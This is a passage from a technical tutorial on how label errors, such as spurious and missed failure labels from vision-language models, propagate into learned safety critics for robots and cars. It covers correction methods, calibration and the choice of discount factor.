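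The test had only 12 spurious labels, so the spurious rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. At those rates, between seven and nine in ten of the failure labels would be wrong. The rates may also differ on ordinary data. Tabbara and colleagues placed the obstacles close to the robot's path, and 88.6% of their runs contained a violation, so their safe frames were probably harder to judge than most.

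A person could review the 583 frames that Gemini flagged. At seven seconds per frame, this would take a little over an hour, compared with about 19 hours for all 10,000 frames. The review would remove the 470 spurious labels but leave the 87 missed failures, which are the more dangerous errors. The reviewer could find some of these by checking the frames just before and after each confirmed failure, but this would not catch events that Gemini missed entirely.

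Spurious failure labels err on the side of caution, but they still need review because even a low rate of them can make many safe paths look unsafe. Suppose 4.8% of safe frames carry spurious labels, independently of one another. A safe path of 30 frames, which is two seconds of video at 15 frames a second, then has a 77% chance of containing at least one. If these labels went straight into the backup as margins, one would be enough to mark the path as unsafe.

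The same arithmetic applies to labelling programs with much better scores. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks for robot arms, each with a program that uses the positions of objects and the forces between them to label whether the robot broke a safety condition. Human reviewers watched videos of 240 runs, knowing the safety condition but not the program's label. If the reviewers' judgments are taken as correct, 95.81% of the runs that the programs labelled unsafe were unsafe (the precision), and the programs caught 98.77% of the unsafe runs (the recall).

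The percentages correspond to 160 unsafe runs caught, 2 missed and 7 safe runs flagged. The reviewers judged only 78 of the 240 runs safe, so the programs flagged 9% of the safe runs. The precision was high because two thirds of the runs were unsafe. If only 2% were unsafe, a spurious rate of 9% would again make about four in five alarms false. Anyone who reuses a labelling program should therefore carry over its spurious and missed rates and recalculate the precision for their own data.

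We also don't know whether the reviewers were right about any of the seven disputed runs. Luo and colleagues note that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video. Their programs count a contact when the force exceeds 0.1 newtons over several frames, which a viewer could easily miss. And because the reviewers and the programs both judged whole runs, their agreement is only weak evidence that a program would mark the right frames.

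### Errors built into the labelling rule

A rule can produce wrong labels even if everyone follows it. In *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, Yang and Sibai (2024) used simulated videos of car accidents. The dataset did not give the time of each collision, so they found the first collision frame by hand and labelled everything from that frame on unsafe. In the five frames before it (half a second), they labelled the states safe and the driver's actions unsafe. They labelled everything else safe, including all runs without an accident.

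They admit that some of these labels may be wrong. The car may already be beyond saving just before the crash because the fatal action came earlier. In the runs without an accident, a reckless action that happened to end well also counts as safe.

Whether the frames just before a crash should be labelled safe depends on how the labels are used. Yang and Sibai trained filters that learn directly from the labels which states and actions are safe. Two of their three methods used control barrier functions, which are safety scores that some available action can always keep from falling below zero. These methods have no minimum backup to pass information about the crash to earlier frames, so it is an error to label a state safe if a crash can no longer be avoided from it. A minimum-based critic needs labels only for the failure set, so labelling the frames before the crash safe is correct.

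Marking the last half second before a crash as failure anyway, as a precaution, can cause problems. The braking car from the previous section needs v²/10 metres to stop. Half a second before a crash at steady speed v, it is v/2 metres from the obstacle. Above 5 m/s it can no longer stop, so the extra labels fall inside the unsafe region and change nothing. At lower speeds it can still stop, so the earliest extra labels wrongly mark safe states as failures. In a car park, where cars move slowly, this rule would make some safe states count as unsafe near every obstacle that a car had hit.

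The action labels are wrong at high speed instead. At 20 m/s, the car has to brake two seconds before the crash to avoid it. The rule labels the car's failure to brake at that point as safe, and labels only the final half second as unsafe, when no action could prevent the crash.

The SafeStage programs also contain a rule of this kind. In one task, a bottle stands on a coffee can that the robot has to move. The program can record a violation as soon as the robot lifts the can, before the bottle falls. Using that violation as a failure label is harmless if the bottle is bound to fall, but the label is spurious if the robot could still lower the can gently. Each program checks only the condition its task is about, so a run that passes may still contain some other accident. For a critic meant to prevent accidents in general, that accident would be a missed failure label.

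### Unsafe examples made from safe ones

Often the only recordings available are of experts who never fail, so some methods generate unsafe examples artificially. The in-distribution barrier function, or iDBF, first trains a network to imitate the expert. At each recorded state, it then picks actions to which the network assigns low probability, simulates one step, and labels the resulting state unsafe.

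An unlikely action can be safe, and the state it leads to may lie on another expert's path. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, found this overlap when they plotted the labels for an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright. Safe and unsafe labels were mixed where the recorded states lay close together. More recordings would make the mixing worse because they would fill the space between the paths.

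The experiments also included ROCBF, a method that labels states on the outer edge of the recorded region as unsafe. In the pendulum task, it wrongly classified states near the upright goal position as edge states. The harm was clearer in a simple navigation task, where a robot had to drive around a circular obstacle and could stop at any time. The ROCBF filter wrongly rated part of the region where the experts drove as unsafe. The robot never collided, but it reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs. The other runs must have timed out at the 300-step limit. With a filter trained on true labels, the robot reached the goal in 86.2% of runs, also without collisions.

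The invented labels also made the filters dangerous in a task with a small flying robot. The robot hit the ground in 65.7% of runs with iDBF and 75.0% with ROCBF, against 1.5% with true labels. We can't attribute the whole difference to the labels, because the filters also trained on different states. The filters were all barrier functions, so the figures do not measure how a minimum backup would behave.

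In a minimum backup, invented failures on both sides of an expert's path would not block that path. But where two experts' paths run side by side, a failure invented next to one can land on the other and block it.

### What the camera cannot show

Some errors remain even if the labels come from a perfect source. When Tabbara and colleagues used camera images to filter the robot arm's actions, the arm sometimes appeared to overlap an obstacle in the main view. Without depth information, the image does not show whether the arm is touching the obstacle or passing in front of it, and the wrist camera shows little of the arm. The researchers name this ambiguity as the main cause when the filter performed poorly in their collision-avoidance tasks.

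The simulator records whether there was contact, so it can label every such image correctly. But the images look the same to the critic with or without contact, so it has to give them one value. That value depends on the training loss. The hinge loss of Nakamura and colleagues averages penalties separately over safe images and failure images. Suppose that a of the N_safe safe images and b of the N_fail failure images look alike and therefore share a score ℓ. Between −δ and +δ, raising ℓ by one unit lowers the average penalty on safe images by a/N_safe and raises the average penalty on failure images by b/N_fail. The loss is therefore lowest at −δ if b/N_fail is larger than a/N_safe, and at +δ if it is smaller.

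Suppose a dataset has 9,800 safe images and 200 failures, and 100 of these images overlap, with a = 95 safe and b = 5 showing contact. Then b/N_fail is 5/200 = 0.025, which is larger than a/N_safe, 95/9,800 ≈ 0.0097, so all 100 receive a negative margin. The 95 safe states count as failures even though every label is correct. If the loss were instead averaged over all images together, the score would be +δ and the five contacts would count as safe.

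A second fixed camera or a depth sensor could resolve this ambiguity, but more labels cannot. A short history of images could also work if the arm's earlier movement shows whether it went in front or behind. The critic must receive the extra information as well as the labeller, because even with correct labels it can't distinguish cases that look the same in its inputs.

### Four treatments for ambiguous states

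A better definition removes some ambiguity. In a block-stacking test, Tabbara and colleagues told their filter to steer the arm to a cube of a given colour when the object of that colour was a cylinder. They note that the right response depends on what the user meant. Similarly, the instructions for the Skittles task could state whether a Skittle on the lip of the bag counts as spilled.

There are four common ways to treat the states that remain ambiguous: label them as failures, leave them out of the classifier's training, give them a margin near zero, or keep a separate failure set for each reading. We can compare these at state a of the earlier fork, where the car must take the left or right lane. This time the right lane contains an object that could be a plastic bag or a stone. Margins are +1 for clearly safe states and −1 for clear failures, and we leave out discounting.

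| Treatment of the object | V(a), left lane clear | V(a), left lane blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Label as failure | +1 | −1 |
| Leave out | +1 | whatever the classifier guesses, at most +1 |
| Margin of +0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Separate failure sets | +1 in both | −1 if a stone, +1 if a bag |

If the left lane is clear, the treatment of the ambiguous state does not change V(a), because the maximum over actions comes from the left lane. Ambiguous states are worth spending time on when they lie on the only way through.

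Labelling an ambiguous state as a failure can only err by marking safe states as unsafe, so it suits ambiguous states that are rare and easy to avoid. If the ambiguous state is in a bottleneck, this label can stop the robot from doing its task at all.

Seo and colleagues apply the same treatment to unfamiliar states, where the world model has too little data to predict what will happen. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. This disagreement, u, enters the margin function directly:

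ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the largest allowed disagreement, and κ is a positive number that sets the scale. If ε = 0.5, κ = 2 and u = 0.7, the new margin is at most −0.4, however safe the predicted state looks, so the backup treats the step as a failure. The measure depends on the current state and action because an unreliable world model often predicts an ordinary next state. An earlier state becomes unsafe only if every action from it leads to an unfamiliar situation or a known failure.

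To choose ε, Seo and colleagues hold back some recordings, measure u on them, and set ε so that u falls below it for at least a chosen share of familiar steps, say 95%. They calibrate by whole recordings because the steps within one recording are not independent. This limits how often a familiar step counts as unfamiliar, but not how often an unfamiliar step counts as familiar, since the held-back recordings contain no unfamiliar steps.

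Treating unfamiliar states as failures has had mixed results when the labels were invented rather than calibrated. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, tested iDBF filters on a simulated robot driving around an obstacle. When the filter received the robot's position, an imitation-learned controller reached the goal in 9.6% of runs, compared with 96.2% without a filter. When the filter received overhead images, the same kind of controller succeeded in 96% of runs, and collisions fell from 36% to 14%. Tabbara and Sibai think the recorded paths lay further apart in the image representation, so fewer safe states were wrongly labeled as failures. But with a simpler controller that steered straight for the goal, the robot collided in 80% of runs even when the filter received images.

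Their own method avoids labelling unfamiliar states. It adds a penalty that lowers the scores of states reached by random actions, while the true labels mainly determine the scores of recorded states. In the task with images, adding the penalty to the filter cut the average collision rate across three controllers from 14.0% to 1.3% and raised the average success rate from 60.0% to 79.3%. These results come from only 50 runs per controller. This filter is also a barrier function.

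One way to handle ambiguous states is to leave them out of training. In the version of that task with known positions, Tabbara and Sibai labelled states inside the obstacle as unsafe and states at least 3 units from its edge as safe, and left out the band in between. With their basic filter, the robot had no collisions under any of the three controllers. This is an easy case, since the robot can stop at any time and the band has clearly labelled states on both sides. They did not test including the band in training.

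The classifier still gives a margin to a state left out of its training, based on the labelled states it resembles, and the backup passes that margin on. If the omitted states form a narrow band between safe and failure states, the margin must cross zero within the band, so the error is limited. For a large group of states with no labelled neighbours, the sign of the margin is arbitrary. Frames left out of the classifier's training should stay in the world model's training data, because otherwise the model doesn't learn the movements they contain, as happened with right turns in the car experiment of Nakamura and colleagues.

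The audit should state how many ambiguous frames someone left out. A labeller can reach any error rate by excluding enough difficult cases.

Giving an ambiguous state **a margin near zero** still leads to a yes-or-no decision, because the filter compares the value with a threshold. In the table, V(a) is +0.1 when the left lane is blocked. A filter with a threshold of zero lets the car continue towards a. With the threshold of 0.3 that Nakamura and colleagues used on the real arm, it intervenes just as it would for a failure. Someone who raises the threshold to allow for delays therefore also changes how the filter treats every ambiguous state, perhaps without noticing.

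The treatment still preserves an order of preference. If the car has to choose between a lorry at −1 and the unknown object at +0.1, the maximum selects the object. If both were at −1, the critic would score them equally. The order is useful only if the trained network reproduces the small margin, and a network whose typical error is 0.2 will not reliably distinguish +0.1 from −0.1.

The trainer can also keep two failure sets, one for a strict reading of what counts as failure and one for a lenient reading, and compute a safety value for each, as with any doubtful labels. Where the two values differ in sign, the operator can choose the reading that suits the task or have the car slow down early enough to get a better look at the object.

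Each failure set should contain all the hazards, because a separate critic for each hazard would miss traps like the fork with both lanes blocked. Tabbara and colleagues observed a similar problem in simulation. When two forbidden objects were close together, moving the arm away from one sometimes drove it into the other.

In one study, training each filter took three to five days on one high-end graphics processor, so the number of readings has to stay small. Training a single critic that receives the reading as an additional input would take less computing time. The researchers built such a critic, which takes its constraint as a sentence, and compared it with separate critics for each object. When the critics were given the true positions of all objects, the results depended on the task. When the arm moved a block, 46% of runs had a collision with the shared critic, 48% with separate critics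 and 76% with no filter. When it wiped a table, the figures were 48%, 18% and 84%. The constraints in this comparison named different objects, whereas a strict and a lenient reading of the same event may differ by one Skittle on the lip of a bag. A shared critic would also have to distinguish those two readings, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can.

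## Fitting a margin function before running the backup

The effect of a label error rate on a safety critic depends on where the labels enter its training. One design uses the raw labels in the update. Each time training visits a state, a person or program labels it +1 or −1, and the critic learns from the target min{ ℓ̃, max over actions of V(next state) }, where ℓ̃ is the label just given. A trainer might use this design if a vision-language model judged every new state while the robot explored. The other design first fits a margin function to all the labels, then freezes it and runs the backup on its output, as Nakamura and colleagues did for the Skittles.

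Both designs give the same safe set when the labels are correct. If the labels have independent errors, raw labels make long safe paths look unsafe, whereas a fitted margin can average the errors out before the backup takes the minimum. The figures below comparing the two designs are derived from the equations, and no experiment seems to have tested both on a safety critic side by side.

### Averaging after the minimum

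A critic trained with squared error learns the average of its targets. With raw labels, that is the average of min{ ℓ̃, V }, where V is the best safety value one step ahead. In every single draw, the minimum is no larger than ℓ̃ and no larger than V. Its average therefore can't exceed the average label or V:

E[ min{ ℓ̃, V } ] ≤ min{ E[ℓ̃], V }

Here E is the average over label errors. The left side is what the critic learns from raw labels, and the right side is what it learns if the averaging comes first. Any gap between them biases the critic towards "unsafe".

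Suppose 10% of the labels on safe states are wrong, and the path ends in a state with value +1. The last state before the end averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 with either the raw labels or the fitted margin. One state earlier, the raw labels give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62, while the fitted margin gives min{0.8, 0.8} = 0.8, and the gap grows with each earlier state.

### Safe paths that turn unsafe

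Take a row of T safe states with no alternative actions, followed by a state with value +1. Each label is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A wrong label sets the target to −1, and a correct one passes on the next state's value, so each step back changes the value to (1 − p)V − p. Adding 1 to both sides shows that V + 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − p at every step. It starts at 2, which gives

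V = 2(1 − p)ᵀ − 1

The term (1 − p)ᵀ is the probability that no label on the path is wrong. The critic therefore rates a path of safe states as unsafe once the path is more likely than not to contain a wrong label. With a fitted margin equal to the average label, V is 1 − 2p at any distance.

| Safe steps ahead | Raw, p = 1% | Fitted, p = 1% | Raw, p = 4.8% | Fitted, p = 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
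| 1 | +0.98 | +0.98 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| 15 | +0.72 | +0.98 | −0.04 | +0.90 |
| 30 | +0.48 | +0.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 69 | just below 0 | +0.98 | −0.93 | +0.90 |

At 15 frames a second, Gemini's spurious rate of 4.8% from the previous section would turn a safe path unsafe after one second. A rate of 1%, which most people would call careful labelling, would do so after 4.6 seconds.

Stopping doesn't help. In the row of five states, the system could stay safe by stopping in s2, but with raw labels the value of waiting there must satisfy V = (1 − p)V − p, and for any p above zero the only solution is −1. Having a choice of routes doesn't help either, because fresh errors occur at the same rate on every route, so taking the maximum over actions can't avoid them.

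Discounting limits the damage, since it gives distant labels less weight. On an endless safe path, the discounted backup settles where

V = (1 − γ)(1 − 2p) + γ[ (1 − p)V − p ]

Solving for V shows that it is negative when γp is larger than (1 − γ)(1 − 2p), or equivalently when

p > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1%, and at γ = 0.9999 it is about 0.01%. Some trainers raise γ during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) raised it from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training a filter whose user can specify the failure with a picture. With raw labels, the tolerable spurious rate would have dropped from 13% to 0.01% as γ rose, and a critic that seemed accurate early in training could later have rated safe states as unsafe. *AnySafe* avoids this problem by fitting the margin first.

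The formulas assume a new label at every visit. If someone labels each recorded frame once and training reuses that label, the errors are fixed, and any averaging happens because the network gives similar frames similar outputs. The compounding then depends on how finely the network distinguishes between frames.

### Missed failures are outvoted

Among single fixed errors, missed failures were the more dangerous kind, because the maximum over actions leads the system into them. When errors are independent across visits, missed failures do less harm than false alarms, because a state whose failure is missed on one visit will probably be labeled correctly on the next, and the −1 then counts in full.

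Suppose a failure lasts one frame, the states after it are worth +1, and labellers miss it with probability m. The target is +1 when they miss it and −1 when they don't, so the average is 2m − 1, which is negative when m is below one half. At Gemini's miss rate of 43.6%, the average is −0.13. This has the right sign, but a small error in the network's estimate could make it positive.

If the failure lasts k frames, raw labels do better still. The value stays at +1 only if all k labels are wrong, so V = 2mᵏ − 1 at the first frame. With two frames and m = 43.6%, V is −0.62. If the failure lasts one second (15 frames), V is negative even when labellers miss 95% of the frames.

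A fitted margin loses this advantage because it averages the labels for each frame separately and assigns 2m − 1 to every failure frame. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the models that Tabbara and colleagues tested, missed 66.8% of failures. If its errors were independent, a two-frame failure would average about −0.11 with raw labels but get +0.34 from a margin fitted to the average label, so the backup would approve it. Fitting first protects safe paths, but it also needs a correction when the labeller misses most failures.

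### How many labels the fit needs

Averaging out label errors works only if the classifier is trained on enough labels for each kind of image. Any error left after fitting stays fixed in the margin function during the backup, and the minimum still picks out the worst such error on the path.

Suppose a safe path passes through 30 kinds of image, and a classifier only counts the labels for each kind. Suppose also that the labels have Gemini's error rates and that their errors are independent.

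| Labels per kind of image | Failure labels needed to call it a failure | Chance of approving a real failure | Chance of blocking the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43.6% | 77% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% | 3% |
| 5 | 2 | 12% | 47% |
| 15 | 5 | 2% | 1.5% |

With five labels, a majority vote nearly always keeps a safe path open but approves more than a third of real failures. Requiring only two failure labels to block a path catches most failures but also blocks about half of the safe paths. With fifteen labels, the same classifier can do well at both catching failures and keeping safe paths open. A neural network doesn't sort images into distinct kinds, but it faces the same trade-off wherever similar images are scarce, as is often the case for failures because recordings contain so few of them.

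### Errors that repeat

If every labeller overlooks candy behind the bag, averaging before or after the minimum makes no difference, because the average label is the same as each labeller's. Both designs learn to treat the state as safe. If labellers always mark a certain kind of safe state as a failure, both designs assign it −1.

Methods that filter suspicious labels help mainly with independent errors. In *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), Li, Das and Taylor trained simulated agents on a teacher's labels of approval or disapproval, some of which were wrong. An older method learned to balance a pole on a cart with 40% of the labels wrong when feedback was unlimited, because correct labels eventually outnumbered incorrect ones, but it struggled when feedback was limited. Their method first trains a classifier on a small set of correct labels. For each new batch, it keeps the labels that best match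 the classifier's predictions, flips those that conflict most with them, and trains both the agent and the classifier on the result. With this method, agents learned three simple simulated tasks from limited feedback with up to 40% of the labels wrong.

Li and colleagues assume that every answer has the same chance of being wrong and that the trainer knows this chance. Failure labels are a harder case. If 5% of the labels are wrong but only 2% of the states are failures, the 5% of labels that disagree most with the classifier may include correct labels on real failures, particularly unusual ones. Flipping those labels would mark real failures as safe.

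### Correcting for known error rates

An audit that has measured the spurious rate ρₛ and the missed rate ρₘ allows a correction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), change the training penalty so that the errors cancel on average. If L_safe is the usual penalty for a safe image and L_fail the one for a failure image, the corrected penalties are

- image labelled safe: [ (1 − ρₘ) L_safe − ρₛ L_fail ] / (1 − ρₛ − ρₘ)
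- image labelled failure: [ (1 − ρₛ) L_fail − ρₘ L_safe ] / (1 − ρₛ − ρₘ)

On average over the label errors, a truly safe image contributes exactly L_safe and a true failure contributes exactly L_fail. The method requires the errors to be independent, their rates to depend only on the true class, and the two rates to add up to less than 1.

The same algebra works on the labels themselves. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, use it to repair noisy rewards. With Gemini's rates, the denominator is 1 − 0.048 − 0.436 = 0.516, and the corrected labels are

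- labelled safe: (0.564 + 0.048)/0.516 ≈ +1.19
- labelled failure: −(0.952 + 0.436)/0.516 ≈ −2.69

A safe label is worth +1.19 and a failure label −2.69. The failure label is larger in magnitude because Gemini labels 43.6% of real failures as safe, and the failures it does catch must offset those errors in the average. With these values, safe states average 0.952 × 1.19 − 0.048 × 2.69 = +1, and failures average 0.436 × 1.19 − 0.564 × 2.69 = −1. Given enough data, a margin function fitted to these labels with squared error would recover the true margins.

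When the backup uses raw labels in its minimum, the correction increases the error on safe states. A false failure label now lowers the target to −2.69 instead of −1. The value on the row of safe states becomes 3.69 × 0.952ᵀ − 2.69, which is negative after 7 steps, compared with 15 without the correction.

Wang, Liu and Li prove that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, converges to the right values with corrected rewards. Their proof covers the ordinary backup, which adds up rewards. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so an error that averages out in the reward also averages out in the value. A minimum lacks this property. In their experiments, corrected rewards improved average scores on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%, but these results are little evidence about a minimum backup on raw labels.

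Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to programs that operate a computer through its screen. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the program had completed its task. They measured the judge's error rates on held-out tasks, separately for each operating system because the rates differed. Training on corrected judgments raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points more than training on raw ones. Each run had only one judgment, at the end, so errors could not accumulate along a path.

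Corrected labels vary more than raw ones, so the fit needs more data. Wang, Liu and Li derive an upper bound on the number of samples that grows with 1/(1 − ρₛ − ρₘ)². This factor is about 3.8 for Gemini's error rates and about 22 for RoboBrain2.0-32B, which labelled 64.4% of safe frames as failures and missed 14.4% of failures. Qwen3-VL-8B labelled every frame safe, so it missed 100% of failures. This makes the denominator zero, and no correction exists.

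Graded margins need a larger version of the same method. A table called a confusion matrix lists how often each true value is recorded as each possible value, and inverting it gives the corrected values. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this noise model to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

When the error rates are unknown, Wang, Liu and Li estimate them from repeated observations of the same state and action, treating the consensus as correct. An error that repeats in every observation would therefore be counted as correct, but an audit against better evidence would catch it.

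#### Weighting the labels instead

The corrected penalty contains a negative term, so with the hinge loss that Nakamura and colleagues used, the penalty for a single image labelled safe falls without limit as the image's score rises. A network that can memorise individual images could therefore lower the penalty by giving them enormous margins. Natarajan and colleagues note that the corrected hinge loss is not convex, which makes it harder to minimise. They also offer a simpler method that only changes the weight of each label.

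Their method sets the classifier's threshold halfway between the rates at which safe states and real failures get failure labels. Gemini gives failure labels to safe states 4.8% of the time and to real failures 56.4% of the time, so the classifier should call a state a failure when more than 30.6% of its labels are failure labels. To move the threshold there, the trainer weights each failure label about 2.3 times as heavily as a safe label. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the threshold would be about 19%, which would recover the failures that a plain majority vote misses. If the rates are unknown, the trainer can tune the weight on held-out data.

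The loss in the Skittles experiment already applies a weighting of this kind, because it averages the penalties separately over the two groups of images. For images that look alike, this puts the line at the overall share of failure labels in the dataset. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames with 2% failures, Gemini produced 583 failure labels, so the line would be at 5.8%. The overall share always lies between the failure-label rates for the two kinds of state, so this loss also gives the correct signs if there is enough data and the errors are independent.

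But 5.8% is only just above 4.8%. If poor lighting raised the spurious rate to 6% for some safe images, those images would all receive negative margins, and the backup would treat them as real failures. Moving the threshold to 30.6% leaves much more room for such increases. It also makes the classifier less likely to label an ambiguous image a failure, so the trainer has to decide whether false alarms or missed failures matter more.

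### Capping missed failures

The corrections above aim for the fewest errors overall. A safety engineer may prefer to limit the share of failures that the margin function misses to, say, 5%, and then make spurious failures as rare as that limit allows. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification.

The standard procedure trains a classifier, scores a separate set of known failures, and uses the ranking of those scores to choose a threshold. With at least 59 independent failures in that set, the procedure can keep the share of failures it misses below 5% with 95% confidence. The threshold then becomes the zero of the margin function.

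In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of mislabelling some of the "known failures". The limit still holds, but the classifier becomes far too cautious. The failure set contains safe cases with safe-looking scores, and the procedure moves the threshold far enough to count nearly all of them as failures.

In one of their examples, scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for serious cases and on 2 for harmless ones, and 15% of the cases labelled serious are harmless. With correct labels, a 5% limit on missed serious cases puts the threshold at 1.64, and the classifier treats 36% of harmless cases as serious. With the noisy labels, the threshold rises to 2.52. The classifier then misses only 0.6% of serious cases but treats 70% of harmless ones as serious.

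The procedure would be useless with Gemini's labels at a 2% failure rate. About 81% of the failure labels are wrong, and the procedure allows at most 5% of frames with a failure label to be rated safe. If the mislabelled frames look like other safe frames, at most 5/81, or about 6%, of safe states could keep a safe rating. A minimum backup on such a margin would leave almost nothing in the safe set.

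Yao and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the apparent missed rate comes from mislabelled cases and subtract it. Their method needs two figures, the share of true failures among the cases labelled failure and the share among those labelled safe. They tested it on simulated data in which 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, with a limit of 10% on the missed rate that the method could exceed in at most 10% of runs. These are the results with 2,000 cases per group:

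| Share of wrong labels assumed | Runs over the limit | Harmless cases misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (too high) | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 3% (too low) | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 26.8% |

Overestimating the noise breaks the guarantee, and more data makes this worse. With 200 cases per group, 13.6% of runs exceeded the limit. An estimate that is right on average isn't enough, because it will be too high about half the time. The user needs an estimate that is almost certainly too low, which means accepting some extra caution. An audit can provide one if it reports the lower end of a confidence interval for each error rate.

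The method also becomes fragile when most failure labels are wrong. The subtracted amount contains the factor (1 − a)/(a − b), where a is the share of true failures among the failure labels and b is the share among the safe labels. In the simulation the factor was 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.06. For Gemini's labels it is about 4.4, so a small mistake in measuring the scores would have nearly eighty times the effect it had in the simulation. It would be better to review Gemini's 583 alarms by hand, which takes about an hour. That would leave 113 confirmed failures, enough to set aside 59 and train on the rest, though frames from the same recording don't count as independent.

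Even a correct limit on the margin applies only to the average failure state. If the margin function misses 5% of failures, the maximum over actions will favor actions that lead through exactly those states. When a failure lasts and its later frames have negative margins, the backup corrects the missed frames. For a brief failure, however, the limit on the margin does not provide a comparable limit on the safety value.

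### Calibration with noisy labels

AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, places the line using a related method called conformal calibration. The method sorts the margins of N held-out failures from lowest to highest and puts the line at the margin in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. With 199 failures and α = 5%, that is the 190th margin. A new failure from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of falling on the failure side, whatever the shape of the distribution.

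This guarantee assumes correct labels. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) examines when it still holds if some labels are wrong. The paper studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, such as "cat or dog", which should contain the true label at a chosen rate. If label errors make the classifier's scores look worse than they are, calibration enlarges the sets, and they contain the true label more often than the chosen rate.

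This held in real data. In a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people, a single person's label differed from the majority's about 5% of the time. The sets calibrated on one label per photograph, with a target of 90%, contained the majority's answer about 93% of the time. In another test, annotators listing the objects in photographs got about 1.75 labels per image wrong, but the calibrated model still kept its share of missed objects within the limit.

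There is no general guarantee, though. Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any kind of label noise, some scoring rule makes the coverage fall. It also fell in a simulation where the rarest class was mislabeled as the most common one. They compare this to medical data in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. Missing a failure label is the same kind of error, because it marks a rare failure as safe.

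AnySafe's version calibrates only on failures. Spurious failure labels add safe-looking margins to the list, which moves the line towards caution, as in the Neyman–Pearson case. Missed failures drop out of the list. If labellers miss failures at random, the remaining ones are still a fair sample, and the guarantee holds with a smaller N. But if they miss the failures that are hard to see, the list contains only easy cases. For example, if 30% of spills happen behind the bag and nobody labels them, a line calibrated to catch 95% of the labelled spills might catch only 0.95 × 70% = 66.5% of all spills.

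### Shifting the threshold instead of the margin

Changing the dividing line after training might seem to require a new critic, since the line defines the failure set that the backup starts from. Agrawal and colleagues prove that it doesn't. As in the undiscounted case, subtracting the same constant c from the margin of every state lowers every safety value by exactly c:

ℓ_c = ℓ − c implies V_c = V − c

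The proof substitutes V − c into the discounted backup. Subtracting c from every input to a minimum, maximum or average lowers the result by c. The margin term therefore contributes −(1 − γ)c and the minimum term −γc, which add up to −c. So V − c solves the equation for the shifted margin, and because that equation has only one solution for γ below 1, V_c = V − c. V_c is negative exactly where V is below c, so the filter can keep its old critic and compare it with c instead of zero.

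AnySafe relies on this theorem. The user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid, and the margin measures how much the current latent state differs from that picture. A small network, trained before the critic, transforms latent states so that their similarity reflects physical distance. One critic can then work for many failure sets, and calibration sets how close the robot may come to each.

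The researchers tested this on a simulated car with thresholds calibrated for forbidden zones of three sizes. The same critic served all three.

| Radius of forbidden zone | Average closest distance | Runs without entering the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.377 m | 90.8% |
| 0.4 m | 0.477 m | 88.0% |
| 0.5 m | 0.569 m | 92.4% |

The closest distance follows the radius as intended, but the car entered the zone in about one run in ten, even though every run began in a state from which it could have stayed out. On a real arm that swept objects across a table, a stricter calibration (α = 0.01 instead of 0.1) made the filter intervene earlier and keep a larger distance.

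The calibration covers the margin but not the learned safety value. For the 0.5 m zone, the researchers set the threshold to catch at least 99.5% of failures. The critic still rated 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, assuming "safe" is the positive class in their figures, as the other reported rates imply. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this gap and assume that the critic's own errors are small. The quality of the fitted margin mattered more, since the share of unsafe states rated as safe rose to 48% when they removed the network that converts latent states and used the raw similarity.

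A shifted threshold can correct an error that is the same everywhere, as with the wall measured a metre too far away.

Raising the safety threshold cannot correct a single flipped label if the margins are only +1 and −1. A pothole that a labeller has marked as safe has a value of +1, the same as good road, so any threshold high enough to reject the pothole also rejects the road. With graded margins, a higher threshold can exclude the pothole, but it also restricts the car everywhere else. If someone has measured one pothole 2 m too far to the left, a threshold of 2 m keeps the car off it, but also out of every lane with less than 2 m of clearance.

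A threshold also can't correct the bias that compounds from raw labels, because that bias grows with the length of the path. At Gemini's rates, a safe state with 30 safe steps ahead has a value of −0.54, while a real failure that lasts one frame and is followed by good road has a value of about −0.13. The safe state's lower value marks it as more dangerous, so any threshold that flags the failure also flags the safe state.

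## Choosing the discount factor

The discount factor γ determines how far upstream a failure label can make the safety value negative. A low γ prevents a spurious label from making the values of distant states negative, but it also prevents real failures that are equally far ahead from doing so. The backup receives only margins, so it can't distinguish spurious labels from correct ones. The trainer has to choose γ based on how long the system can delay a failure after it becomes unavoidable.

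### Why discounting leaves one solution

In the row of five states, the undiscounted backup had several solutions because stopping in s2 made that state's value depend on itself. The same happens wherever a system can loop, such as when a car circles a roundabout.

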